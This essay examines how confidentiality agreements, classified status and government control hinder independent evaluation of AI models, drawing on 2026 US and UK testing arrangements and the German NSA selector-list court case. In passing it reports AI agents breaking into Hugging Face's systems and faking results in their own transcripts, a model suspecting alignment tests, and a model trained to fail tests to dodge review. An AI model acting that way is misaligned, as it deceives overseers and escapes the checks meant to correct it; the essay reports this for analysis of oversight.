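A holds eight of the twelve items. Three of the eight came from B or C under a clause that requires their consent, so E sees five items, or about 42% of the total.

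E may be unable to work out that percentage. If A can name the three items it is withholding, but E does not know about the four that A lacks, E will think it has seen five of eight items, or about 63%. If A is not allowed to mention the three items either, E will count five out of five and may believe it has seen everything.

The overall percentage also doesn't show that all seven missing items concern the adapted system that C's officials use, while all five visible items concern the original model. E wanted to know whether the adapted model still refuses dangerous requests, but it has seen none of the seven items that bear most directly on this. If E published a favourable report about the original model, readers could easily take it as reassurance about the adapted one.

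Even if B and C let A share everything they had sent it, E would see only eight items. E would need an agreement with B to see more, and B might still refuse to show the server logs because they contain requests from C's officials. If B cooperated fully and C did not cooperate at all, E could add B's two reports, the adapted weights and the filter settings, for a total of nine items.

E could reasonably ask A for a list of what is missing, but even a title can reveal a secret. From the title "B's report on a filter failure in March", E would learn that B runs a filter and that it failed in March. A vaguer entry, such as "one document from a partner", would still reveal that A has a partner, which A may have promised to conceal. If the partner is a government, secrecy laws may also forbid the disclosure. A also cannot list items it doesn't know about, so if B changed the filter settings without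 telling A, A could give E an honest but incomplete list.

### Four obstacles that look alike

An evaluator may be told that something is unavailable for any of four reasons, and needs to find out which one applies because each has a different remedy.

If A doesn't have the item, as with B's server logs, E has to ask B for it. A can still tell E which company runs which part of the system, if its contracts allow it to.

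If A has the item but may not share it without B's consent, as with B's technical report, E should ask whether A has requested that consent. Until A has asked B, E does not know whether B objects.

An agreement may also forbid A from saying that an item exists, which is the hardest obstacle for E to detect. E can ask at the outset whether any agreement prevents A from describing relevant evidence. A might be unable to answer even that, but E would then know from the refusal that the evidence may be incomplete.

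Finally, A may be free to share the item but cite B as an excuse not to. E could check by asking to read the clause or by asking B whether it objects. If A says the clause itself is confidential, E cannot tell an excuse from a real prohibition without B's help. The case is harder if A accepted a broad confidentiality clause, or never sought an exception for evaluators, because the restriction suited it. A would then be describing its contract truthfully, even though it had helped create the obstacle.

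### Has a partner's agreement blocked an evaluator?

No evaluator in the evaluations described so far has publicly attributed missing evidence to a developer's agreement with a partner. Concern about such agreements therefore rests on how the contracts work and who holds the evidence.

The incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face offers a partial test, because more than one company had relevant records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used two main sources, both from OpenAI: a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. For Hugging Face's side, METR cites the company's public timeline, which says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts supported that date.

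METR could answer most of its questions without Hugging Face's internal records. It had agreed with OpenAI to study which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and collaborated, and whether they hid their actions. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. From this sample, it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

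The agreement did not cover the extent of the security breach or whether the agents had used the board to attack other targets. An investigator would need evidence from Hugging Face to establish independently what the agents had read, copied or changed on its systems, and evidence from other companies to check for further victims. In discussing its limitations, METR mentions neither a refusal by Hugging Face nor an agreement that kept the company's evidence from METR. Because the scope was narrow, the investigation did not test whether Hugging Face would have shared that evidence.

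Hugging Face's logs could also have helped check OpenAI's evidence. The agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained faked results for some actions. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An agent would have had to falsify Hugging Face's logs as well as its own transcript to hide an action from anyone comparing the two.

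The agents also used other companies' systems. They prepared the attack from a test environment that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and passed some files through outside services. METR left some of OpenAI's search terms out of its report because the terms named third-party services that nobody had yet publicly connected with the incident. The report does not attribute the omission to a contract, and the omission does not show that METR lost access to evidence.

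The lack of a documented case is some evidence that partners' agreements have not openly and repeatedly derailed evaluations. But it is weak evidence about jointly developed systems, because evaluators have mostly studied a developer's own models and how the developer uses them. Evaluators may also have chosen questions they could answer with the available evidence.

The silence means even less if blocked evaluators cannot speak. Suppose ten independent evaluations each have a 30% chance that a partner's agreement blocks important evidence. If a blocked evaluator can say so publicly only one time in ten, the chance that none of the ten complains is (1 − 0.3 × 0.1)^10, or about 74%. If a blocked evaluator can speak half the time, that chance falls to about 20%. These figures are invented too, but they show that silence is informative only if evaluators are fairly free to break it. Brundage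 and colleagues found that the public can rarely read evaluators' contracts, so outsiders can't easily judge how free evaluators are.

Apollo's forthcoming reports on OpenAI may be more informative, because Apollo will list the questions it could not assess. Apollo could cite a partner's agreement as the reason it could not assess a question, if OpenAI is free to tell Apollo about the agreement and Apollo is free to mention it.

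## When a government is the partner

Two companies that have promised to keep each other's information secret can agree to let an evaluator see it. This is harder with a government partner, because the law often protects its secrets in addition to the contract. An official who discloses classified material without authority may commit a crime, and the developer cannot give permission on the government's behalf.

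A government may use a model as a customer, supply secret data to train it, or test it as an evaluator. The US government is both a customer of the leading American developers and an evaluator of their models.

### Customer, data supplier and evaluator

A government customer mostly wants to hide how it uses the model. Its requests can reveal whom it is investigating or what it is planning, so the logs may be classified even if the model is the ordinary commercial one. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". If a developer and a defence ministry did agree on limits, an evaluator would need to see the ministry's logs to check whether it was keeping to them. The developer might not have a copy,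 and could not lawfully hand it over if it did.

Training a model on classified data can make the model itself classified. Under US classification rules, new material that incorporates classified information normally takes on its classification. Officials could reasonably apply this to weights trained on classified files, since models can sometimes reproduce their training data. A person generally needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement with the government and an official need to know to see classified information. If ministry C in the hypothetical case had similar rules, evaluator E could be barred from querying the adapted model, whatever contract it signed with developer A.

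When a government evaluates a model, it creates new secrets, including its test questions and findings. If government testers send a developer a report on its model, the developer may need the government's consent to show the report to an independent evaluator, because the government wrote it. The testers may also have promised to protect the developer's information, in which case the evaluator would need consent from both the government and the developer to see the report.

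Evaluators from another country may be in an even weaker position, because a clearance from their own government gives them no right to see a foreign government's secrets. Intelligence services handle such cases under the third-party rule.

### The US testing agreements

The US government signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, announced them in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda of understanding gave the institute access to the companies' models before and after release. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

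On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda.

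By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it models with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could measure what the models can do when they don't refuse. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. In some respects, this access is deeper than most private evaluators have had.

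The public knows much less about the confidentiality terms. NIST's announcement mentions information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, which implies that developers hear about at least some findings. It does not explain whether a developer can block publication, or whether it may pass the centre's findings to a private evaluator such as METR.

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is slightly more specific. It provides for a voluntary review in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026), this access is subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, nondisclosure and the protection of intellectual property. These requirements protect the developer's information from misuse by the government, but the word "appropriate"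 leaves the details to officials.

The test that decides which models the review covers is also secret. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the order told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and setting the threshold for review. The order gave the director of the National Security Agency a leading role. An outside evaluator could therefore learn that a model was above the threshold but be unable to check the measurement.

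### Reports and rules that the government did not publish

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. According to Gizmodo, the Journal relied on unnamed sources and identified the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials. The Journal reported that the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its sources expected the centre to continue its evaluations and share the results within the government.

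On 4 August, officials briefed technology companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, on the review framework and told them that the White House would not publish it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) adds that the review applies only to closed models, which their developers tightly control.

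The White House did not explain the decision when Semafor asked. Forlini thought the reason might be national security, but that officials might equally have wanted to avoid comments from outside researchers. Because of the secrecy, people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not know enough to join the voluntary scheme.

More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right then asked for the framework's release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according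 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

CAISI also moved closer to the White House. By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to one of the White House's offices. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the story, notes that the centre had no permanent head and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics feared that political appointees might soften its findings to suit the industry,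 while others thought closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money.

The reporting line matters more because the centre no longer publishes reports. If it did, outside researchers could compare them with their own tests and might notice a softened conclusion. Nothing reported so far shows that the White House has changed a finding, but people outside the government would have little chance of detecting such a change.

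### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

The British government has tested frontier models since 2023 through its AI Security Institute, which relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra model at around the same time.

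Anthropic announced, with little explanation, that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to give domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. This suggests that the government had some say over who received the model, but Anthropic did not mention a confidentiality agreement or classified information.

Three weeks later, on 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to ensure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also argued that the developers are American and that Washington had treated every earlier frontier model the same way (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security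 Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to comment.

The request probably helps explain the Mythos 5.1 decision, though the published reports do not establish that the request came first. The official described an existing policy, which would fit with Anthropic's behaviour. The British test of Astra fits less well with that policy, unless American testers had already finished with the model.

In June, the US government had also imposed export controls that stopped foreign users from accessing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though it later lifted the controls. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) connects these restrictions with British fears of growing protectionism. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that developers needed government approval for the lists of partners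 that would receive their strongest models, although the White House called the arrangement voluntary.

A government can therefore block an evaluator even when it owns none of the information the evaluator wants. Anthropic created Mythos 5.1, and the institute could have tested it without seeing any American state secrets. A better confidentiality clause would not have helped, because the stated objection was to sharing the model before the US review.

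The United States reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models early with the institute (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change the next day but was cautious about how long it would last. He said countries that rely on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan, 2026).

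The institute has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The result is awkward for a developer, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The institute still published it, which shows that an evaluator with pre-release access can publish some of its findings, even about a powerful model.

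### Models adapted for classified use

Developers also make versions of their models for classified government work. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models for US national security agencies, and limited access to people who work in classified environments. Anthropic said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other models but refused less often when handling classified information. This change makes sense for intelligence analysts, whose ordinary documents might otherwise trigger refusals, but an evaluator would want to know whether it also weakened refusals that should remain.

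Government evaluators are the most likely to get access to classified models. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, to give feedback. A private evaluator would need cleared staff and permission from both the agency and the developer. Lawmakers could create licensed evaluators with clearances, but a licence to test commercial models would not by itself give access to classified ones.

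Findings are likely to pass more easily from private evaluators to governments than the other way. Cleared officials can read METR's public reports and apply them to a classified model. If they find that a certain kind of request defeats the classified model's safeguards, they may be unable to tell METR, even though the public version may share the flaw because both come from the same original. The officials might tell the developer, which could then correct both versions. A private evaluator who later tested the public model would find it improved but would not learn what had been wrong or how long the flaw had existed.

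The legal scholar Ashley Deeks examines the wider problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). National security agencies are one black box, because secrecy keeps the public, and often legislators and courts, from seeing what they do. An AI system is another, because even the people who use it may be unable to explain its output. Deeks argues that when these agencies use AI, it becomes much harder to check whether the government is acting lawfully and competently, and to hold it accountable when it isn't.

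Government secrecy and the difficulty of understanding AI models make each other worse, because each undermines the usual remedy for the other. When an agency works in secret, a democracy typically relies on a few cleared people to question its officials. But if the officials used an AI system to choose a surveillance target, they may not be able to tell those reviewers why it chose that person. When a model is hard to understand, many independent researchers can normally probe it and compare results. If the model is classified, most of them can't get access, possibly including those best able to explain its behavior.

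This argument is weaker if the government has strong evaluators of its own. They can test classified models directly, and developers already give them versions with the safeguards removed. But a centre with $10 million a year and no permanent head is a poor substitute for a whole research field, and its informal reporting line gives outsiders less reason to trust its independence.

### What secrecy protects

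Governments have good reasons to keep some of this material secret, including the tests themselves. Suppose a model can solve half of the 100 tasks in a test of hacking skill. If a developer trains it on the answers to 40 of them, it may score 70 instead of 50. A developer that wanted to avoid review could instead train the model to fail those 40 tasks, which would lower its score to about 30. Test questions may also draw on classified knowledge of how foreign hackers operate, or on flaws in software that people still use.

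Governments, like developers, have good reason to keep ways around a model's safeguards confidential, at least until someone fixes the weaknesses. The same concern applies to models that find security holes in other software, and gives some support to the American wish to secure government systems first. But it is a stronger reason to delay a wide release than to exclude an allied testing institute, which could test the model under strict controls and might find weaknesses the Americans missed.

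Secrecy can also make developers more willing to cooperate. A company may hesitate to hand over a model that has no safeguards if it expects the government to publish everything it learns, and in a voluntary scheme the company can decline.

None of these reasons easily justifies withholding the whole review framework. Officials could publish the deadlines, the kinds of models covered, the rules on sharing results and the procedure for disputes while keeping the test questions classified. The developers most able to game the review attended the August briefing, so withholding the framework from the public does little to stop them, but it prevents private evaluators and allied governments from learning what the American reviewers examine and which findings might be shared with them.

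## The third-party rule in intelligence sharing

Outsiders can learn more about the third-party rule than about the terms of the US testing agreements, because courts have published rulings on it.

### What the rule forbids

The third-party rule bars an intelligence service from passing on a foreign partner's intelligence without the partner's consent. The service may also use the intelligence only for the purpose for which the partner sent it, unless the partner agrees to another. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, in *Surveillance by intelligence services*, calls the rule the dominant principle of international intelligence cooperation.

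A service can break the limit on use even if nobody new sees the information. For example, it would break the limit if a partner sent it a phone number to help find a terrorist suspect and it used the number to spy on a trade negotiator instead. Both limits can restrict an overseer's access to a file. Showing the overseer the file may count as passing it on, and the partner can also object that it supplied the file to fight terrorism, not for an inquiry into the service's conduct.

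Courts rarely enforce the rule against a service. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Order of 13 October 2016*, observed that services follow it because they all want confidentiality and want their partners to consider them reliable. Many of their agreements are memoranda that are not legally binding, although a 2003 agreement between the EU and NATO on the security of information contains the rule. A service that breaks the rule is therefore at greater risk of losing a partner's reports than of being held liable in court.

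### What the rule protects

The rule protects sources, because a report can reveal where it came from. If only four people attended a meeting, a summary of what they said may be enough to identify the informant. The originator usually knows which details could expose a source, but the recipient may not.

The third-party rule also protects trust between intelligence services. Once a service shares a valuable report, it no longer physically controls it and has to rely on the recipient's promise not to pass it on without permission. Germany demands the same promise when it shares its own intelligence.

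A less obvious purpose of the rule is to stop one report from reaching an analyst by several routes and looking like confirmation. Suppose an analyst thinks a rumoured plot is as likely to be real as not, and each informant would report it 70% of the time if it was real and 30% of the time if it wasn't. One report raises the probability to 70%. Three reports from separate informants raise it to 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. But if all three came from one informant through three different services, the probability is still 70%. The rule makes the analyst less likely to count the same report three times because the originator can keep track of who has it.

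Some of these purposes are stronger reasons than others for withholding intelligence from an overseer. An overseer who reads a report in a secure room and doesn't send it to another service cannot create false confirmation. Like any new reader, the overseer does add a small risk to the source. The effect on trust is harder to judge because it depends on what the partner thinks of the overseer.

### The NSA's search terms

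Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, took over an American listening station at Bad Aibling in Bavaria in 2004. In return, it searched the communications it intercepted there on behalf of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and sent back the results. The NSA supplied the search terms, called selectors, which were mostly email addresses and phone numbers. *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* (2015), an article on the specialist blog Electrospaces, puts the total by 2013 at about 690,000 phone numbers and 7.8 million internet identifiers. The second figure is high partly because the system counted each technical spelling of an email address as a separate selector, and one address could have about 20.

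The BND and the NSA had agreed not to target Germans, and to target other Europeans only on a few topics. The BND filtered the NSA's selectors automatically, but until late 2013 it mainly looked for signs of a German connection, such as addresses ending in ".de".

The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, set up a committee of inquiry after the press reported in 2013 that the cooperation had affected Germans and EU offices. In February 2015 the committee asked for evidence of what the BND knew about NSA spying on German targets or interests, and how German authorities had reacted. The BND found several lists of NSA selectors that it had rejected. The government gave the committee other evidence but withheld the lists. It had asked the United States for consent and had not received it. It argued that handing over the lists without consent would breach a confidentiality agreement and damage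 Germany's ability to work with other services.

Two opposition parties, Die Linke and the Greens, took the government to the Constitutional Court on the Bundestag's behalf. They lost.

### Why the court sided with the government

The court agreed that, in principle, parliament's right to collect evidence covered the lists. The judges thought that cooperation between services across borders made oversight more necessary, because foreign authorities made some of the decisions and the Bundestag could not question them.

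The court also rejected the simplest version of the government's defence, that the agreement with the United States could by itself limit parliament's right to evidence. That right comes from the constitution, which ranks above international agreements. The government also could not ordinarily treat parliament as an outsider. The Bundestag has its own secrecy rules, backed by criminal penalties, and the court accepted that leaks are possible in all three branches of government.

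The government won because the court accepted its prediction that the United States would share less intelligence after a breach, which would weaken German security. The judges found this plausible but did not examine it closely, because the constitution gives the government wide discretion in foreign policy and the court reviews its forecasts of another state's behavior only to a limited extent. In a press release, *In the particular case of NSA selector lists* (2016), the court added that even a temporary drop in sharing would probably leave an intolerable gap in security.

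Against this, the court weighed how much the lists would add to what the committee already knew. The government had described the selectors, the filtering and the number of rejections, and an independent expert had inspected the lists and reported on them. The judges considered the names of the targets "more a matter of general and political interest" than something the committee needed for its work.

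This is probably the weakest part of the reasoning. With the names, the committee could have checked the expert's categories itself and asked the BND why it had let a particular address through. Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of the committee, told reporters that much of the BND's illegal practice "will remain in the dark" (DW, *Court rules out access to NSA's 'selectors' list*). In the headline of *Selektoren-Urteil des BVerfG*, von Achenbach and Nešković (2016) accused the court of dwarfing parliament. They also noted that the judges had decided the case without an oral hearing for reasons of secrecy.

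### Who decides who is a third party

The court described the rule as a "prohibition reserving consent", meaning that the recipient may disclose the information if the originator agrees. The recipient must make all reasonable efforts to obtain that agreement, a duty for which the judges cited a Canadian decision. A government that refuses an overseer's request because of the rule must therefore first have asked its partner for consent. The German government had asked, and had kept the committee informed about the talks.

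More controversially, the court held that the originator decides who counts as a third party. The United States had expressly said that it regarded the committee as a third party, and it did not regard an inquiry as part of the purpose for which it had supplied the selectors. The court therefore rejected the argument that neither the American nor the German services could have regarded an overseer as a third party because both knew that parliaments oversaw them.

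The court did not decide whether the rule generally applies to parliamentary overseers. The result depended on what this partner had said about this committee. A partner that had accepted the committee as part of the German state could have allowed access under the same rule. Two services could agree in writing whether the rule covers overseers before they share anything. If they don't, the partner can decide later, when it already knows what the overseer is looking for.

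Germany's G 10 Commission, which supervises restrictions on the privacy of communications, also asked the court for the same list, as Fox News reported in *Top German court rejects lawmakers request for NSA targets*. In its *Beschluss des Zweiten Senats vom 20. September 2016*, the court held that the commission was not the kind of body that could bring such a case, so it did not consider whether the commission was a third party. The court's other chamber later issued its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020*, which requires Germany to ensure that the rule does not obstruct oversight of the BND.

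### The person of trust

The independent expert was Kurt Graulich, a former judge of Germany's Federal Administrative Court. The government had offered to let a "person of trust" read the lists and report to the committee. The committee accepted and drew up the questions, and the governing parties chose Graulich.

Graulich's public report to the Bundestag (2015) describes how he worked. His contract was with the government but guaranteed his independence in method and judgment. He spent nearly four months in closed-off rooms in the BND's new Berlin building, where a BND lawyer answered substantive questions and a BND engineer helped with technical ones. He met officials from the Chancellery, the head of government's office, every week. He then wrote a classified version of his report for the Chancellery, another for the committee, and a public version.

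These arrangements may have made it easier for the government to treat his inspection as an internal matter. They also made him dependent on the BND to explain its own records. The court held that his work did not satisfy the committee's right to evidence, because he was not acting as an arm of the committee. Yet it counted his report among the reasons the government could withhold the lists.

Graulich found that the main list contained 39,082 selectors. After he grouped the different spellings of each address or number, 62% of the remaining entries belonged to government bodies in EU countries. The NSA had submitted the email addresses of the entire office staffs of some European governments, which he considered a serious breach of the agreement. Most of these addresses had been in use for more than 100 days before the BND blocked them. He also found that the station had actively searched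 for 401 addresses or numbers belonging to people or organisations with German constitutional protection, 261 of them for more than three months. For another 239, the database did not show how long the search had lasted.

But the main list amounted to less than 0.5% of the roughly 8.5 million selectors, and it contained only those the BND had rejected, sometimes years late. Any improper selectors the BND had never noticed would be missing from it, so the opposition wanted an examination of all the selectors as well as access to the lists.

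Graulich could not establish why the NSA wanted most of the targets. American staff had recorded a reason for each internet selector, but the two services used different database systems and the BND could not read the reasons. He informally invited the NSA to discuss the breaches, but it did not accept. He also could not say how many people the surveillance had affected. Some records no longer existed, including a collection of between 10,000 and 12,000 email selectors that a BND employee had found in 2013 while searching for European government addresses.

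The third-party rule caused only some of these gaps. Because of it, the committee had to accept Graulich's categories and could not see who the targets were. If the committee had won in court, it would have seen the names but not the NSA's reasons or the missing records, because the BND did not have them in usable form. Graulich concluded from this that joint surveillance should not begin until each side can read the other's reasons for every search term.

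Outsiders could check some of his work using the public version. Writers at Netzpolitik, a German news site, noticed that he had described certain internet telephone selectors as email addresses, when these services use a different, similar-looking kind of address. The error was small, but committee members might well have missed it.

Graulich also considered the selectors the NSA's intellectual property, because the NSA had invested in producing them. He compared them to a town's database of land values, which a German court had protected from a publisher that used it without permission. He concluded that Germany could use the selectors only for the joint project, and pointed out that the same principle keeps other branches of a foreign government from seeing German selectors without Germany's consent.

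### The argument for exclusion

The case for keeping overseers away from a partner's intelligence has four premises:

1. Partners share intelligence only if the recipient assures them that it will stay confidential.
2. Showing the intelligence to an overseer breaks that assurance.
3. Partners would then share less.
4. The loss of intelligence would do more harm than the loss of oversight.

If any one of them fails, so does the argument.

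There is good evidence that partners insist on confidentiality. The rule appears in formal agreements, and courts in several countries have recognised it. But partners also share because they want something in return. At Bad Aibling, for example, the NSA received intercepted communications, and according to the BND, it accepted the BND's rejections of selectors without objection. A partner that depends on the exchange may accept some conditions it dislikes. It is also less clear that it would insist on secrecy from a vetted overseer as firmly as from the public.

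Whether showing a file to an overseer breaks the assurance depends on what the partner was promised. Wills (2015), in *Democratic and effective oversight of national security services*, a paper for the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, argues that neither law nor practice should treat overseers as third parties. Wills sees no good reason to trust them less than ministers or intelligence officers if they have procedures for protecting sensitive information. This is persuasive on leaks, and the German court said something similar about parliament, but a partner may have other worries. A committee of inquiry includes opposition politicians who want to hold someone responsible, and even if it leaks nothing, its conclusions can embarrass the partner or end a joint operation. A small permanent body of experts would probably alarm a partner less.

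The German case gives some support to the prediction that partners would share less, but not as much as the ruling implies. The government told the court that the United States had already taken steps in response to recent events and had announced further consequences if Germany handed over the lists. The committee never received the lists, so the steps cannot have been a reaction to its reading them. They show at most that the United States was willing to respond to exposure or political pressure. The court kept classified details out of its published reasons, so readers cannot tell what the steps were or how much intelligence Germany lost.

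The threat of further consequences is more direct evidence, but a partner has good reason to make such a threat even if it wouldn't follow through. The government also had an interest in believing the threat, since the lists recorded the BND's failures as well as the NSA's. Cooperation can also shrink for other reasons. In May 2015 the BND itself suspended its use of the NSA's internet selectors because they came without readable justifications.

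Even if partners would share less, refusing access is justified only if the expected harm outweighs the benefit of oversight. That benefit depends partly on what the overseer can learn in some other way. Let *V* be the value of full access, *S* the value of a substitute such as Graulich's report, *L* the harm if the partner cuts back, and *p* the probability that it does. Refusal is then justified if *p* × *L* is greater than *V* − *S*. If *V* is 10, *L* is 40 and there is no substitute, the government would need to show a probability above 25%. If the substitute is worth 6, a probability above 10% is enough. A good substitute therefore gives the overseer useful information but also makes it easier to refuse the original. The court used no numbers, but Graulich's report counted against the committee in roughly this way.

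The court came close to making *L* decisive regardless of the other values, because it considered even a temporary drop in sharing intolerable. Critics had argued that a state should sometimes change the terms of a partnership, or end it, if it could not be reconciled with parliamentary oversight. The judges answered that Germany might then lose essential knowledge for a long time. That is a serious concern in counter-terrorism, where one missing report can lead to deaths. But the court applied this concern to the whole partnership without asking how much sharing would stop or for how long.

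In 2015 the Bundestag's permanent intelligence oversight committee examined selectors that were the BND's own, so no partner could object. Its investigators found that the BND had targeted the French foreign minister, the FBI and the World Health Organization, among many others. By December the committee had counted about 3,300 targets outside the goals the government had set. According to *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND*, German media reported that at least three BND employees would have to resign, and the service's leadership would in future have to approve politically sensitive selectors. The government also promised tighter rules after Graulich's report, but the inquiry committee could not examine the NSA's individual targets in the same way.

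The argument for exclusion also leaves out that the secrecy benefited the United States. The NSA's conduct was under investigation, and the third-party rule let the United States decide whether the investigators could see the evidence. The Council of Europe's Commissioner had warned of this in 2015, in recommendations published with Wills's paper. The recommendations call on member states to ensure that neither the third-party rule nor originator control restricts overseers' access, since otherwise foreign bodies would have "an effective veto" over democratic oversight. When the Commissioner, Nils Muižnieks, presented the paper that June, he called Europe's oversight systems "largely ineffective" (Council of Europe, *Reinforcing democratic oversight of security services cannot be further delayed*, 2015).

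The recommendations do not bind governments, and some states exclude certain overseers by statute. Wills limits access to what an overseer needs for its mandate and current work, and the Commissioner wants overseers to protect whatever they receive. Within those limits, the overseer rather than the foreign partner decides what is relevant.

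## States that give overseers access to partners' intelligence

Overseers in Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden can read a foreign partner's intelligence without the partner's consent, because these countries regard them as part of the state that received it, not as third parties.

### The overseer as part of the receiving state

A service's analysts, its lawyers and the responsible minister may read a report from abroad without asking the partner that supplied it. Supporters of access, such as Wills, say the overseer belongs in the same group. The law that sets up the service usually also sets up the body that checks it, so a partner that deals with the service also accepts its overseer. In commercial contract terms, the overseer is an authorised recipient from the start.

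How convincing this argument is depends on what the partner had reason to expect. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to infer that a partner had agreed to such access merely because the partner knew that parliaments oversee intelligence services. A state has a better case if a statute names the overseer, gives it access to the service's files and punishes it for leaks, because the partner can then read the terms before it shares anything. The case is also stronger if the overseer reports in secret, because its role is then much like that of the service's own lawyer.

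Supporters also argue that partners gain from oversight because a well-supervised service produces more reliable intelligence. This may be true over many years, but it does little to predict how a partner will react when the overseer is investigating the partner's own actions, as in the dispute over the NSA's search terms.

### Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden

Belgium's overseer, the Standing Intelligence Agencies Review Committee, works under an Act of 1991. Parliament appoints its three members, who hold high-level security clearances and commit a crime if they reveal secrets learned on the job. The intelligence services must send the committee their internal rules unprompted, and the committee can demand other documents it considers necessary. Its investigators can question staff and seize files. The main exception protects ongoing criminal investigations. If an officer wants to withhold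 a secret because revealing it could put someone in physical danger, the committee's chair decides. The Act has no exception for material from abroad.

The committee has used this access to examine how the services work with foreign partners. It complained that the directives from Belgium's National Security Council gave no clear criteria for when a service could start cooperating with a foreign counterpart and send it data. The directives also did not limit how the counterpart could use the data, or add safeguards for countries with weaker data protection. The committee repeated the complaint in its next report, and the council adopted a directive on this in 2016. The committee approved of exchanging information about foreign terrorist fighters when the Defence Ministry asked for its opinion, but said it would continue to oversee activities involving several countries.

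In the Netherlands, the Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) has similar powers under a 2017 Act. Ministers, heads of services and staff must give it whatever information it considers necessary. It can also search the services' data directly, which lets it find documents it did not know existed. Its members and staff have a legal duty of secrecy, and it uses classified annexes for findings that would expose sources or methods.

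Dutch law also requires the services to assess a foreign service before cooperating with it. The assessment must consider the foreign service's place in a democratic system, its country's respect for human rights, its professionalism and reliability, its legal powers and its protection of data. The Dutch services record the result in a "weighting note", which CTIVD can read, so the committee can check the reasons for a partnership as well as the reports that come out of it.

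Sweden has one oversight body that checks the Security Service's handling of personal data and its use of secret surveillance, and another that checks military and signals intelligence. Secrecy generally does not prevent a Swedish authority from giving information to the body that supervises it, and the secrecy rule that applied to the information still applies once the supervisor has it. A foreign partner might still worry about carelessness, but it has no reason to think that the transfer makes the file easier for the public to obtain.

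### Norway and Canada

Norway's parliament elects the seven members of its EOS Committee, none of whom are members of parliament. Under a 1995 Act, the committee can demand access to the intelligence services' archives, registers, premises and installations, and its decisions about what to inspect are binding. Officials who disagree can have a reasoned protest recorded but cannot refuse. The committee must not seek more classified information than it needs and must, as far as possible, take account of the need to protect sources and information received from abroad. A partner's wish for secrecy is therefore a reason for restraint, but the committee decides how much weight to give it.

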